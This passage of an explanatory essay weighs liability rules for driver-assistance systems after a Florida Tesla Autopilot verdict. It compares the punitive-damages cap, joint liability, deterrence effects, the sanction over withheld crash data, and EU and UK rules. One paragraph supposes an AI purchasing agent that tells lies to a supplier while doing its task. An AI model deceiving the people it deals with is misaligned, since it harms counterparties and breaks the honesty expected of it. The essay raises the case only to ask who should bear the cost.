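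One issue on appeal is Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is normally three times the compensation. The claimants say the cap is three times the full $129 million, or $387 million, which is well above the award. The Washington Legal Foundation says only Tesla's share counts, which would reduce the punitive damages to $127.71 million. It adds that the US Constitution doesn't permit punitive damages greater than the compensation Tesla owes.

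Under joint liability, the victims could have demanded the full $129 million from Tesla, minus whatever McGee had already paid them. The EU directive has a similar rule, because a third party's contribution does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. Leaving McGee's settlement aside, Tesla would owe the following amounts in millions of dollars:

| Rule | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
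|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's verdict | 42.57 | 200.00 | 242.57 |
| Joint liability, with the same punitive damages | 129.00 | 200.00 | 329.00 |
| Florida's cap, applied to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| Joint liability without punitive damages | 129.00 | 0 | 129.00 |

Joint liability would add $86.43 million to the compensation Tesla owes. It might also preserve the punitive award, since $200 million is less than three times $129 million. A rule about who should compensate the victims could therefore change how much a court may punish Tesla, even though Tesla's conduct would be the same.

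### What each rule costs

When each defendant pays only its own share, victims bear the risk that a defendant cannot pay. The jury found McGee responsible for two thirds of the harm, and McGee's share was $86.43 million, far more than most drivers or their insurers could pay. Benavides Leon's parents and Angulo had done nothing wrong, but they had little hope of collecting that full amount and would have to absorb whatever McGee could not pay. Joint liability would shift that risk to Tesla, which is fairer to the victims but could make a company that was 33% responsible pay for everything.

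It also affects how much a manufacturer will spend on safety. Suppose better monitoring of drivers would cost Tesla $100 million and prevent one crash like this. The monitoring is worth having if the harm really amounts to $129 million. A company that expected to pay that full amount would install it, but one that expected to pay only $42.57 million would save money by leaving it out.

Punitive damages can have the opposite effect. A company that expects to pay $242.57 million for such a crash has a financial reason to spend $200 million to prevent $129 million of harm. The risk of such wasteful spending is smaller if many victims never sue or cannot prove their case. If just over half of such crashes led to an award of this size, the company would pay about $129 million per crash on average.

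The Washington Legal Foundation, which takes the defendants' side, argues that almost any safety feature, including seat belts and airbags, could make some drivers less careful, so fear of liability might lead manufacturers to keep useful features off the market. This is a good reason not to hold companies liable whenever a reckless driver misuses their product. But few people take their eyes off the road because they have an airbag, whereas a car that steers itself makes looking away feel safe. Tesla could also have kept Autopilot on the market and limited where it worked.

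A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. Electrek reports that the bill died in committee in March 2026. Such limits would reduce overdeterrence, but they might leave companies with too little reason to correct a known danger, particularly if each company already pays only its own share.

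Companies also have more control over the evidence than their victims do. According to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the claimants did not exist. Few claimants can afford such an expert. The EU's presumption of a defect gives manufacturers a reason to disclose evidence, but some may have to pay even though their products were not defective.

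If manufacturers pay more, users might take less care. This is probably a small problem for ordinary driving, since careless drivers can still die, go to prison or lose their licence. It is more serious for a firm that uses a purchasing agent. If the developer had to pay for every lie the agent told, the firm's manager would have little reason to read its messages, and if the firm had to pay, the developer would have less reason to fix the agent. Both would have a reason to prevent lies if the supplier could claim from either of them and the one that paid could recover a share from the other.

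Victims can receive compensation and still have nobody to blame. If a self-driving car kills a child in Britain, the insurer pays, the person in the driving seat has committed no driving offence, and perhaps nobody at the manufacturer was careless. Her parents would be much better off financially than if they had to prove a defect, but they might feel nobody had answered for her death. The 2024 Act partly addresses this by making it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies as a result. If the company was honest and careful, it would have committed no crime, but inspectors appointed under the Act could still investigate and tell her parents what went wrong.
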